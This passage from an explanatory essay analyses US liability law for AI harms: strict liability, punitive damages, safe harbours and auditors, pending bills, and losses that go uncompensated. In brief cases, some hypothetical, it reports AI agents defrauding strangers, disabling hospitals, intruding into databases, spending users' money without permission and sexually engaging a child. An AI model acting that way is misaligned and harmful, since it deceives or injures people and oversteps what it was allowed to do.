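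But the bill does not address his objection about benefits. A model that can find security flaws helps people repair them as well as exploit them. Once such models are widespread, posting another one online might prevent more attacks than it enables. A strictly liable developer would still pay for the damage from the attacks its model enabled, with no reduction for those it prevented.

Strict liability could also push some developers to publish their models' weights, which is riskier than giving customers access through the developer's own servers. A developer that runs the model on its servers has records that can show who used it in an attack. If anyone can download the model, victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. Developers therefore have a reason to publish weights under both strict liability and negligence, but under negligence, choosing the more dangerous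 option without a good reason would itself be evidence of carelessness.

In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, University of Michigan law professor Kyle Logue defends strict liability without claiming that AI is abnormally dangerous. He would make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of AI systems, regardless of fault. He argues that the companies are the easiest to deter, while consumers change their behavior little when they expect to bear the loss. This rule would help the 300 families without requiring a court to decide how dangerous the model was.

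### When the damages exceed the company's assets

Any liability rule works less well on a company that cannot pay the damages. Ramakrishnan argues that in such cases strict liability gives worse incentives than negligence. In his example, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster. A disaster would cause $1 trillion in property damage under the cautious release and $5 trillion under the riskier but more profitable one.

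Suppose the company's assets are $800 billion. Under strict liability it would lose all of them in either disaster, so its expected loss is $8 billion whichever release it chooses. Society's expected loss is $10 billion for the cautious release and $50 billion for the other. The company has no financial reason to prefer caution, so it chooses the release that earns more. Strict liability doesn't affect this choice because the two disasters are equally likely and differ only in damage beyond the company's assets.

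Under negligence law, the cautious release might persuade a jury that the company had taken reasonable care, and the company would then owe nothing. If caution raised the company's chance of winning by ten percentage points, that caution would be worth $800 million to it (1% × 10% × $800 billion). The company's lawyers could use that figure to argue for the cautious release, but they would have no such argument under strict liability. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would preserve some of this incentive, since the developer could still try to prove that it had been careful.

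In his second example, the possible loss is $200 billion, and a developer worth $5 billion can choose between three safety programmes. Multiplying his figures gives the last two columns of this table.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Society's expected loss | Developer's cost plus expected loss, if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
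| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

A strictly liable developer would choose the basic programme, at a total expected cost of $60 million. But society would be best off with the comprehensive programme, which avoids another $1.8 billion of expected loss for an extra $190 million.

If courts treated the advanced programme as reasonable care, a developer could adopt it for $50 million and owe nothing after an accident. Choosing the basic programme has an expected cost of $60 million, so negligence law would improve the outcome. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid that $60 million, and would do better to choose the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt both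 of the better programmes. On his own figures, the incentive is strong enough only for the advanced one, and only if the developer can be confident of winning in court. He has shown that negligence performs better than strict liability near insolvency, but he hasn't shown that it performs well.

Weil accepts that a company already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to avoid doing more damage. He proposes making companies pay for that risk earlier, while they still can.

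### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil explains that he wants to use punitive damages to bring what developers expect to pay roughly into line with the harm they expect to cause, rather than to punish them. No court could collect the damages for the largest catastrophes, so when a smaller accident revealed that a developer had risked one, the court would make the developer pay for that risk on top of compensating the victims.

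Take an invented system with a 1% chance of a $1 billion accident and a 0.01% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the smaller accident is $10 million, and from the catastrophe $1 billion. If the developer expects to pay only for the smaller accident, it will take account of about 1% of the harm it is risking. To make up the difference, the punitive award in the smaller case must satisfy:

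1% × award = 0.01% × $10 trillion

The award comes to $100 billion, or 100 times the $1 billion in compensation.

If the smaller accident were ten times as likely but a tenth as costly, with a 10% chance of causing $100 million in damage, the expected loss would still be $10 million. The award would fall to $10 billion, which is still 100 times the compensation. Weil's method would therefore work best where modest accidents are fairly common, because more companies could afford the awards. If the developer in the first version had only $50 billion, at least half of the $100 billion award would be uncollectable and the insolvency problem would return.

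The method addresses Ramakrishnan's trillion-dollar example. Suppose each release also has a 10% chance of causing a $1 billion accident. The punitive award after that accident would be $100 billion for the cautious release and $500 billion for the riskier one. A company with $800 billion could pay either, so its expected punitive bill would rise from $10 billion to $50 billion, in proportion to the danger to society, and it would again have a strong reason to choose the cautious release.

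This result depends on a court knowing the probability and size of a catastrophe that has never happened. If its true probability were 0.001% instead of 0.01%, the correct award in the original example would be $10 billion, not $100 billion. Weil hopes that technical researchers can help produce the estimates, but experts' estimates of such risks differ by much more than a factor of ten.

The smaller accident also has to be connected to the larger danger, because a developer might fix the faults that cause embarrassing minor accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil would therefore base the award on how much the precautions that could have prevented the minor accident would also have reduced the catastrophic risk.

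In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, Weil concedes that liability is poorly suited to uninsurable risks that are unlikely to cause smaller accidents first as a warning. He adds that it could not sensibly make one laboratory pay for the harm that follows when its progress leads rivals to hurry.

Even if the awards deterred developers perfectly, they would not compensate the victims of a catastrophe. The $100 billion would go to the people hurt in the smaller accident, on top of full compensation for their losses. Weil's earlier draft, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggested diverting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. If a fund instead kept the whole award for future victims, it would cover 1% of a $10 trillion loss.

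### The limits on punitive damages

American courts could not make such awards under current law. States generally allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, so a developer that was merely careless, or was strictly liable without being careless, would not have to pay them. Weil acknowledges this, and also that there is no precedent for basing an award on harm that never occurred. He thinks judges have the power to change both rules but expects legislation is more likely to do so.

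Legislation would not remove the Supreme Court's due process limits on punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the company had sold an Alabama doctor a repainted car as new. A jury awarded him $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages, and the state's highest court cut the punitive award to $2 million. The U.S. Supreme Court found even the reduced award grossly excessive. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the punitive award compared with the harm, and what civil penalties the law imposed for similar conduct.

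In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. It declined to set a fixed maximum, but said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. It added that where the compensation is already large, due process may allow punitive damages only up to the same amount.

These limits would remove most of the deterrence from Weil's proposal. In the original example, a nine-to-one ratio would allow a punitive award of $9 billion. If the developer had a 1% chance of having to pay it, its expected punitive damages would be $90 million, for a catastrophic risk worth $1 billion. A one-to-one ratio would reduce that $90 million to $10 million. A careful developer would also have a good argument that its conduct was not reprehensible, and the Court treats reprehensibility as the most important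 consideration.

The Court has sometimes counted potential harm when reviewing punitive awards, but only harm to the claimant. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld a $10 million punitive award on only $19,000 of compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. Weil's supporters could argue that $100 billion is likewise small compared with a potential loss of $10 trillion. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court made the limit to the claimant's harm explicit and ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for injuring people who are not part of the case. Nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside the earlier lawsuit.

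A statute setting out the formula in advance would give developers fair notice, which was one of the Court's concerns in *Gore*. It might also persuade judges that the awards are a price for risk rather than a punishment. Nobody has tested that argument, and a ratio of 100 to 1 would make for a difficult first test.

### An economic model of extreme risk

An economic model by Chen and Hua, published in *The Economic Journal*, partly supports charging companies more than the actual loss in ordinary cases. The model covers AI products that can cause both ordinary accidents and extreme ones so large that full liability is impractical. Companies decide how autonomous to make their products and how much to spend on safety research.

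In Chen and Hua's model, raising liability for ordinary losses above the actual harm can make society better off, even when it reduces research, because it discourages companies from giving their products too much autonomy. If the research lowers AI's risks in general, a well-designed liability rule can produce efficient levels of both autonomy and research. If the research is aimed specifically at extreme risk, no liability rule in the model is fully efficient, and regulation limiting that risk can do better.

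Suppose a $100 million research project would halve the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe without affecting smaller accidents. Using the earlier figures, the project would save society an expected $500 million. But if courts charged a fixed $100 billion after every smaller accident, the developer would expect to pay $1 billion with or without the project, so it would gain nothing by funding it. By contrast, a general reduction in autonomy would lower the developer's expected damages because it would make the smaller accidents less likely.

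Weil's formula could avoid this problem in principle, since the award would fall to $50 billion if the catastrophe became half as likely. The developer would then save $500 million by spending $100 million. But a court would have to recognise and measure the reduction in a risk that has never materialised, whereas a regulator could require the research directly.

### The AI LEAD Act

The main proposal in Congress for a federal liability rule is more modest than Weil's. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people injured by them bring products liability claims under federal law. This would settle whether AI systems are products, which states have answered inconsistently, and give victims of an accident in several states a common basis for their claims.

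The bill uses familiar grounds of products liability, such as unsafe design and inadequate warnings. It does not declare AI development abnormally dangerous or authorise the punitive awards Weil proposes. If courts required proof that a reasonable alternative design existed, as many states do, the bill would not help a victim of AI behaviour that no known design could have prevented.

Ramakrishnan is open to strict products liability limited to egregious behaviour, such as a chatbot confirming a user's psychotic delusions. He accepts that it might weaken incentives near insolvency, but thinks this may be worth accepting because it would compensate victims more reliably when the company could afford the damages.

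The Senate sent the AI LEAD Act to its Judiciary Committee. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Durbin did not stand for re-election in 2026, so another senator would then have to reintroduce it.

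## The case for limiting liability in return for verified safeguards

Weil and the Future of Life Institute want AI developers to face more liability than they do now. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, thinks developers may soon face too much. He is open to giving legal protection to those who meet agreed safety standards, so that a company could know before an accident whether it had done enough.

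### Why Ball distrusts open-ended liability

In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, Ball traces the problem to the mid-twentieth century, when a group of judges and scholars made manufacturers liable for many more injuries. They expected companies to buy insurance and compete on safety. Ball thinks the results were mostly bad. He writes that many vaccine makers went out of business or left the American market, that malpractice insurance rates rose 30% a year from the late 1970s to the early 1980s, and that towns removed the diving boards from their swimming pools.

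Ball's main example of a jury overruling the experts is the litigation over the weedkiller Roundup. Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper in California, developed cancer after a broken hose soaked him in it. A jury awarded him $289 million, which courts later cut to $21 million, and Roundup suits have since cost the manufacturer more than $10 billion. Ball objects that the Environmental Protection Agency and the World Health Organization had both judged the product unlikely to cause cancer. But in 2015 the WHO's own cancer research agency classified the active ingredient as probably carcinogenic, and Johnson's lawyers relied on that finding, so the jury was choosing between experts who disagreed.

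The rest of Ball's history suggests that liability drove some useful products and services off the market. It doesn't show how many injuries liability prevented, and Ball concedes that nobody can know how many lives strict liability saved. He objects mostly to strict liability and suggests negligence as a more lenient alternative.

Software companies have mostly escaped all this, partly because their users accept contracts that disclaim responsibility. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball predicts that AI could end the exemption, since judges can apply tort law to it without waiting for a statute. He considers two compromises:

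- A central regulator, which could be a government agency or a private body like the one that oversees stockbrokers, would set technical standards. Developers under its supervision would get either complete protection from suits or a firm limit on their liability.
- Companies or a standards body would write down best practices, and following them would protect a developer. A company that preferred its own methods could still sell its product and rely on its insurance.

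The second compromise, a best-practice safe harbour, would reverse an old rule of negligence law, that following common industry practice does not guarantee protection from liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Hand still held the owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A safe harbour could have protected the owners. It would also protect AI developers who all skipped the same useful test, unless the people writing the standards required that test before the industry adopted it.

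Ball also sketches a more experimental system, in which AI companies and their business customers would use AI to negotiate contracts that set who pays for which harms. Developers who took part would be protected from tort suits. The 300 people who die in the hypothetical accident have no contract with the developer, so their families would depend on terms that other people had negotiated. Ball says the contracts could provide for bystanders, but he doubts the system would suit catastrophes. He suggests handling those through narrow technical standards or a collective insurance scheme like the nuclear industry's.

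### Independent verification organisations

A safe harbour needs somebody to check that a developer has met the standard. The leading proposal is for the government to license or designate private auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Developers would hire an IVO of their choice to examine their safeguards, and officials would supervise the IVOs. Supporters hope that specialist firms will keep up with the technology better than a government agency could, and will compete to develop better tests.

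Fathom, a non-profit, is the idea's most active promoter. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the state's IVO bill, names Fathom as the bill's sponsor. Fathom (2026) also welcomed the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require the largest developers to use IVOs. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommends IVOs in a paper that Fathom sponsored, so the paper should not count as independent support.

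An auditor that relies on developers for income has a reason to be lenient. Regulators can forbid fees that depend on the result, but a developer can still hire a different auditor next time. The risk is greater if passing an audit brings legal protection, because the developer has more to gain from a lenient auditor.

### What a safe harbour does to a lawsuit

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical accident has passed its audit and the bereaved families sue. How the lawsuit proceeds depends on the form of the liability protection.

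If the statute grants immunity, the developer asks the judge to dismiss the case and shows that it met the conditions. The families can argue that it didn't, or that an exception applies, such as one for recklessness. If they fail, the case ends, probably before discovery, and they may never see the developer's internal test results.

A presumption of reasonable care lets the case continue, but the families must produce evidence that the developer was careless despite passing the audit. They would have to prove carelessness in a negligence case anyway, so a weak presumption changes little. A presumption matters much more if the statute requires unusually clear evidence to overcome it, or bars the jury from inferring carelessness from the agent's behaviour alone. The second rule would cancel Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine for audited developers.

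Under a cap on damages, the families prove their case in the usual way and then share a limited sum with the other claimants.

The table compares these rules for the accident's $10 billion in deaths and property damage. For illustration, it assumes that claimants would normally have a 60% chance of winning, that a strong presumption halves this chance, that the cap is $1 billion, and that the developer can pay.

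| Protection | Chance that claimants win | Damages if they win | Expected compensation | Expected loss left uncompensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | $10 billion | $6 billion | $4 billion |
| Strong presumption | 30% | $10 billion | $3 billion | $7 billion |
| Cap | 60% | $1 billion | $600 million | $9.4 billion |
| Immunity | 0% | $0 | $0 | $10 billion |

After the audit, a developer with immunity also gains nothing in court by doing more than the standard requires. Under a presumption, a developer could still lose the case if an email showed that it had found a new danger and ignored it, so it has a reason to act on what it learns. A presumption therefore seems better suited to a technology whose dangers often appear after release.

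### The SAFETY Act of 2002

Congress has already tried a version of this exchange with the SAFETY Act. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, companies were reluctant to sell security technology because they feared ruinous lawsuits if it failed to stop another attack. The Act lets them submit a product or service to the Department of Homeland Security, which reviews its safety and effectiveness and can grant two levels of liability protection.

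The first level, designation, requires the seller to carry an amount of liability insurance set by the department. It caps what victims of a terrorist attack can recover from the seller at that amount and bars punitive damages. The second level, certification, adds a presumption that the seller has a complete defence. Claimants can overcome that presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when it submitted information to the department.

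If a similar law required the developer in the hypothetical accident to carry $1 billion of insurance, the families and property owners would share that $1 billion, or 10 cents for each dollar they had lost. That is a poor result for them, but the requirement should at least make some money available.

The comparison with AI has limits. The SAFETY Act applies only to acts of terrorism, in which someone else attacks and the protected technology fails to prevent the harm, whereas an AI agent that disables hospitals on its own causes the harm itself. A general AI model is also harder for officials to review than a baggage scanner, because the scanner has one known purpose and the model has an enormous number of uses.

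Courts also haven't settled how far the Act extends. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, MGM Resorts, which owned the hotel he fired from, sued more than 1,000 of the victims. It argued that the Act barred their claims because the concert's security contractor had a certification. MGM settled for $800 million, and no court ruled on the argument.

### California keeps the auditors and drops the shield

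California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. An earlier version would have given developers of certified models a legal presumption in civil suits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no immunity, presumption or cap. An audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a suit over harm from AI.

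A jury could therefore find the developer negligent even after hearing that it had commissioned an audit. Courts already treat compliance with most safety standards this way, so SB 813 changes tort law very little. Failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself make a developer liable either.

Hiring an IVO is voluntary under the law, which gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs. Some summaries still describe a new state AI commission, but that was in older versions of the bill, not the one Newsom signed. A voluntary audit gives a developer evidence that may help it in court, but an unfavourable report could help the other side more.

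### A proposed shield in Illinois

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would go much further. Under the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, it would have to publish a transparency report and a safety protocol, and follow the protocol. The bill would not create a fund for victims.

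The bill defines a critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused in one of two ways. Either someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acts without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Creating such a weapon counts only if it causes that much harm, although Quartz (2026) listed it as a critical harm in its own right.

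The hypothetical accident would probably qualify, since the agent acts by itself and kills 300 people. If the developer had published its documents and followed its protocol, the families would have to prove recklessness or intent to recover, not just carelessness.

The bill would also protect developers only when the harm was large. At $10 million a death, a careless developer whose agent killed 99 people and did no other damage could owe $990 million, but it would owe nothing if the agent killed 100. The bill also wouldn't require anyone outside the company to check the safeguards. The protocol must describe whether and how the developer uses outside assessors, but a developer could apparently comply by saying it uses none.

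OpenAI backed the bill, saying in a statement carried by Quartz that it supports "approaches like this" because they focus on reducing the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems. Experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) thought the bill was unlikely to pass, and on 22 May the Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). In July the state instead enacted SB 315, which requires the largest developers to undergo independent audits. Legal Examiner notes that the law gives injured people no new way to sue. SB 315 shows that a state can require audits without offering protection from lawsuits in return.

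### What Congress might do to state tort claims

Federal law can override state law, a power called preemption. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. For three years, it would block state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Development means what a developer does before deployment.

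Commentators disagree about how much state regulation this would remove. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the preemption sweeping, while Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* argues that he overlooks that it covers only model development. But according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan and McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft expressly preserves common-law remedies, so the families could still sue for negligence. A new state statute making developers strictly liable for training dangerous models would be more vulnerable to preemption, because it would target development and would not be common law.

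In July, Obernolte and Trahan moved the draft's safety rules into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its preemption is narrower than the draft's and has no expiry date. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers related to catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing, and incident reporting. It preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, but it does not mention the common law.

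That omission could cause litigation. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on certain state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked common-law suits. The FRONTIER Act would likewise block any "other requirement" in its three areas. A developer sued for failing to warn hospitals about its agent might argue that the suit imposes a disclosure requirement. The families would have a good answer, since negligence law applies to everyone. A claim that the developer released the model carelessly also seems to fall outside the three areas. Restoring the June draft's words about common-law remedies would remove most of the doubt.

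The bill's liability shield protects the auditors. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO over a model it had assessed only for deaths or serious injuries caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. In the hypothetical accident, the owners of the $7 billion of damaged property could not sue the IVO. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, which gives it some reason to be careful but would not compensate the victims.

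Treating the bill's audit standard as proof of reasonable care would also be unwise. An IVO would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but a court deciding negligence would also ask whether a further precaution was worth its cost. A model with $1 billion of expected benefits and $100 million of expected harm would pass the IVO's test even if its developer had skipped a $1 million precaution that would have halved the expected harm.

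*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped the bill would get a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Like the AI LEAD Act, the bill will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it.

### Whether prevention can justify the loss to victims

If the law protected a developer from suit and no fund compensated victims in its place, the families and property owners in the hypothetical accident would bear the whole $10 billion loss, except for what their own insurance paid.

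Supporters of safe harbours can reply that good standards prevent more harm than lawsuits repair. Ball thinks liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme losses. If he is right, removing liability would weaken deterrence only slightly. Fear of lawsuits also discourages developers from investigating their own models. A safe harbour could reduce that fear, because sharing bad test results with an auditor would help developers earn protection.

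Granting immunity in return for safeguards could leave victims better off as a group, because lawsuits would compensate so little of their loss. In the $60 billion accident, they could expect to recover $6 billion, or 10%. If the accident has a 2% chance of happening, the expected uncompensated loss is 2% of $54 billion, or $1.08 billion. If immunity persuaded the developer to adopt safeguards that halved that chance, victims would get no compensation, but their expected loss would fall to 1% of $60 billion, or $600 million. As a group, they would come out ahead whenever the safeguards cut the risk by more than 10%. If we count only the $10 billion in deaths and property damage, lawsuits would compensate 60% of the loss, so the safeguards would have to cut the risk by more than 60%.

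But this comparison attributes the entire improvement to the safe harbour. If the developer would have adopted the safeguards anyway, or if the government could require them, immunity would deprive victims of compensation without making anyone safer. The case for immunity depends on IVO audits greatly reducing the risk of a catastrophe, but nobody has measured how much they reduce it, and California has not yet written its criteria for designating the auditors. A rebuttable presumption needs less evidence to justify it, because victims of a careless developer could still win. Pairing the liability protection with a compensation fund, as Congress did for childhood vaccines in 1986, would keep victims from bearing the losses themselves.

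## Which large-scale harms tort law would leave uncompensated

Most of the $60 billion loss in the invented accident would go uncompensated, even if no safe harbour applied and every victim could prove that the developer was careless. Courts exclude several kinds of loss that a widely used AI system could easily cause. Strict liability would not fix this by itself, because the rule for abnormally dangerous activities also covers only physical harm.

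### Lost income

Under the economic loss rule, American courts generally hold that people have no duty to take care to avoid causing strangers purely financial losses. If an AI system crashes a courier's van, he can claim the repair bill and the income he loses while the van is in the garage, because that lost income results from damage to his own property. But if the system takes down a warehouse's software and leaves him with nothing to deliver, he has no claim, even if he loses the same amount.

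The Supreme Court's leading case is *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927). Workers at a dry dock carelessly damaged a chartered steamship's propeller, and the charterer lost the use of the ship for the two weeks it took to replace the propeller. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes rejected the charterer's claim, reasoning that wronging the ship's owner did not make the dock liable to everyone who had a contract with the owner.

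*Ultramares v. Touche* (1931) applied the same idea to information. Accountants had certified that a rubber importer was worth more than $1 million when it was insolvent, and a lender that relied on their certificate lost its money. New York's highest court threw out the jury's negligence award of about $187,000. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The court did let the lender try again to prove fraud.

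His fear is still the main reason for the rule. An explosion can injure only so many people and buildings, but the loss of income can keep spreading. A shop with no deliveries sends its staff home, they spend less at the café next door, and the café orders less from its baker. Judges also point out that businesses can buy insurance or bargain with their suppliers for protection. And some of the income moves to other businesses rather than being lost to society, as when a customer finds one shop closed and spends $100 at the next.

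This last argument is weaker when software fails nationwide. If every shop in a city is without deliveries, customers can't buy from another shop nearby, so more of the lost income is a real loss, although people will make some of those purchases a week later.

The rule is nevertheless secure in the states that matter most for AI. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused to compensate local businesses that lost customers when a four-month gas leak drove thousands of residents from their homes. New York's highest court had ruled the same way in 2001 against shops that lost trade after part of a Manhattan office tower collapsed and the city closed surrounding streets. New Jersey is the best-known exception. In *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), its Supreme Court let an airline sue for business it lost when a chemical leak forced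 the evacuation of its terminal, because the airline belonged to an identifiable group that the defendant should have known was at risk. A logistics firm that relied on the agent in the invented accident might meet that test, but a shop three steps down the supply chain probably would not.

### AI agents that cheat strangers

The rule also protects a careless developer whose agent commits fraud. Ramakrishnan imagines that a user tells an agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent defrauds a stranger to do so. The developer never properly tested the agent for dishonesty. But the stranger has lost only money and has no relationship with the developer, so the developer is in the same legal position as the accountants in *Ultramares*.

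He compares this with a famous stock trader whose pet parrot escapes and starts making plausible remarks about the markets. Nobody thinks the trader should pay a passer-by who invests on the parrot's advice. Most people would feel differently about a company that built and released a fraudulent agent, but current law treats the two cases alike.

Ramakrishnan wants courts to close the gap with a new duty. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. A victim would still have to prove that the developer was careless.

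Ramakrishnan relies partly on the promises many developers have made to governments to guard against such behaviour. This seems the weakest part of his argument, since he concedes that a victim would have trouble showing that she relied on any such promise. *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) gives him better support. An investment bank's employee had defrauded a third party, and New York's highest court let the victim sue the bank for careless supervision because the bank knew or should have known that he was likely to commit fraud. The dissent objected that this was a textbook case of pure economic loss. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer is closer to the wrong than the bank was, because the developer made the agent, while the bank only hired the employee.

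He keeps the duty narrow by rejecting a general duty to avoid helping others commit fraud, because someone who teaches a teenager to code should not ordinarily have to answer in court for the teenager's later frauds. He leaves open whether a developer should pay when an AI agent tells a lie that no reasonable person would have believed.

Ramakrishnan is also tentative about AI agents that make unauthorized offers. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible (Haykel 2025, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*). Ramakrishnan doubts that American contract law would hold a business to a malfunctioning model's offer, and sees a plausible case for letting the customer sue a careless developer.

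One of Ramakrishnan's examples closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face. A model repeatedly enters someone's database without damaging it, and the owner has to spend heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. A person who did this might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But Ramakrishnan argues that the owner has no remedy in tort. He cites *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), in which California's Supreme Court refused to treat unwanted emails as trespass when they had not harmed Intel's computers. Under his proposed duty, a company in Hugging Face's position could at least claim the cost of its investigation.

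The shops and drivers in the hypothetical accident would gain much less. The agent's conduct toward the hospitals would have been a crime if a person had done it, but the agent only interrupted the shops' supplies. Ramakrishnan does not propose extending the duty to them, which would create the unlimited liability that Cardozo feared.

### Emotional harm

A claimant with a physical injury can recover for the distress that goes with it. A claimant without a physical injury usually has to fit one of a few exceptions. Many states let her recover if the defendant's carelessness put her in immediate physical danger or killed a close relative as she watched. Some relationships also create a duty, such as the one between an undertaker and the family of the dead. In the hypothetical accident, a daughter who watched her father die might therefore have a claim, but a son who spent the week frantic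 about a mother who turned out to be safe would not.

None of these exceptions helps a child who is severely distressed but physically unharmed after a chatbot draws him into sexual conversation. Being the company's customer usually does not help him either. In *Gupta v. Asha Enterprises* (2011), a New Jersey court held that a restaurant owed no duty to protect Hindu vegetarians from the distress of learning that it had served them meat. A claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress requires intent or recklessness, which is hard to prove against a developer that was only careless.

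Ramakrishnan thinks the child plausibly ought to have a remedy, but he opposes a general duty to avoid upsetting people. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, some users compared the loss to the death of a friend, and a general duty could have let them sue. His narrower duty would cover the child's case but not theirs, because sexually exploiting a child is outrageous when a person does it and discontinuing a product is not.

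### Losses too small to sue over

In February 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without his permission, according to Haykel. Hardly anyone would sue over $31.43. If the same fault cost a million people that much, they would lose more than $31 million in total and would need a class action to recover it.

A company's terms of use may prevent a class action. Vincent and Liza Concepcion sued AT&T because it had charged them $30.22 in sales tax on a phone it advertised as free. Their contract required them to bring claims individually and in arbitration, a private alternative to court. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that federal law required California to enforce those terms. An AI company can use similar terms to keep its customers out of a class action, but the terms do not bind strangers whom its agents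 harm.

To sue as a class, claimants who can get into court must persuade a judge that their common questions outweigh their individual ones. This would be difficult for the ten million households that lost $200 each to the AI adviser described earlier. They share the question of whether the adviser was badly designed, but each household's loss depends on what it owned, what advice it received and whether it followed that advice.

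To collect damages in federal court, each person must also have suffered a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could recover for the false label. If an AI system stored similar accusations about millions of people, those whose files nobody had opened would face the same objection.

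Customers may also fail to recover by claiming that they overpaid for something unsafe. In April 2026 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by Southwest Airlines passengers who had experienced no safety incident but said that the airline's safety failings had made their tickets less valuable. Mondaq's *Wanna Get Away?* predicts that the reasoning will spread to other products. Courts could dismiss claims by chatbot subscribers who say they would have paid less if they had known about its flaws. The Supreme Court has not settled whether a class action can proceed if some members of the class were not harmed. It declined to take up the question in June 2025, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance v. Jama*.

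### Contracts that cap the damages

A business that buys access to a model has a contract with the developer, so it doesn't have to establish a duty in tort. But software contracts commonly exclude lost profits and cap other damages, often at the previous year's fees. Under such a cap, a hospital that paid $2 million a year for an agent and lost $40 million when the agent failed could recover at most $2 million, or 5% of its loss.

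The cap does not bind patients, who never agreed to it. A bereaved family could sue the hospital for having no backup, and the hospital might not be able to recover more than $2 million from the developer. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from CSIS, the Washington think tank that recommends IVOs, warns that such caps push the remaining risk onto deployers and then onto consumers.

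Courts usually enforce liability caps in contracts between businesses. Under a related principle, also called the "economic loss rule", a customer who has lost only money must generally sue under the contract and cannot avoid its limits by calling the same complaint a tort. In many states a cap does not protect a company that was grossly negligent, meaning its conduct was far worse than ordinary carelessness. This gives a customer with a large loss a strong reason to allege gross negligence, as Delta Air Lines did after the largest recent failure of shared software.

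### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency phone lines. One supplier's mistake stopped thousands of businesses at once. AI did not cause the outage, but damage from a widely used AI agent might spread the same way.

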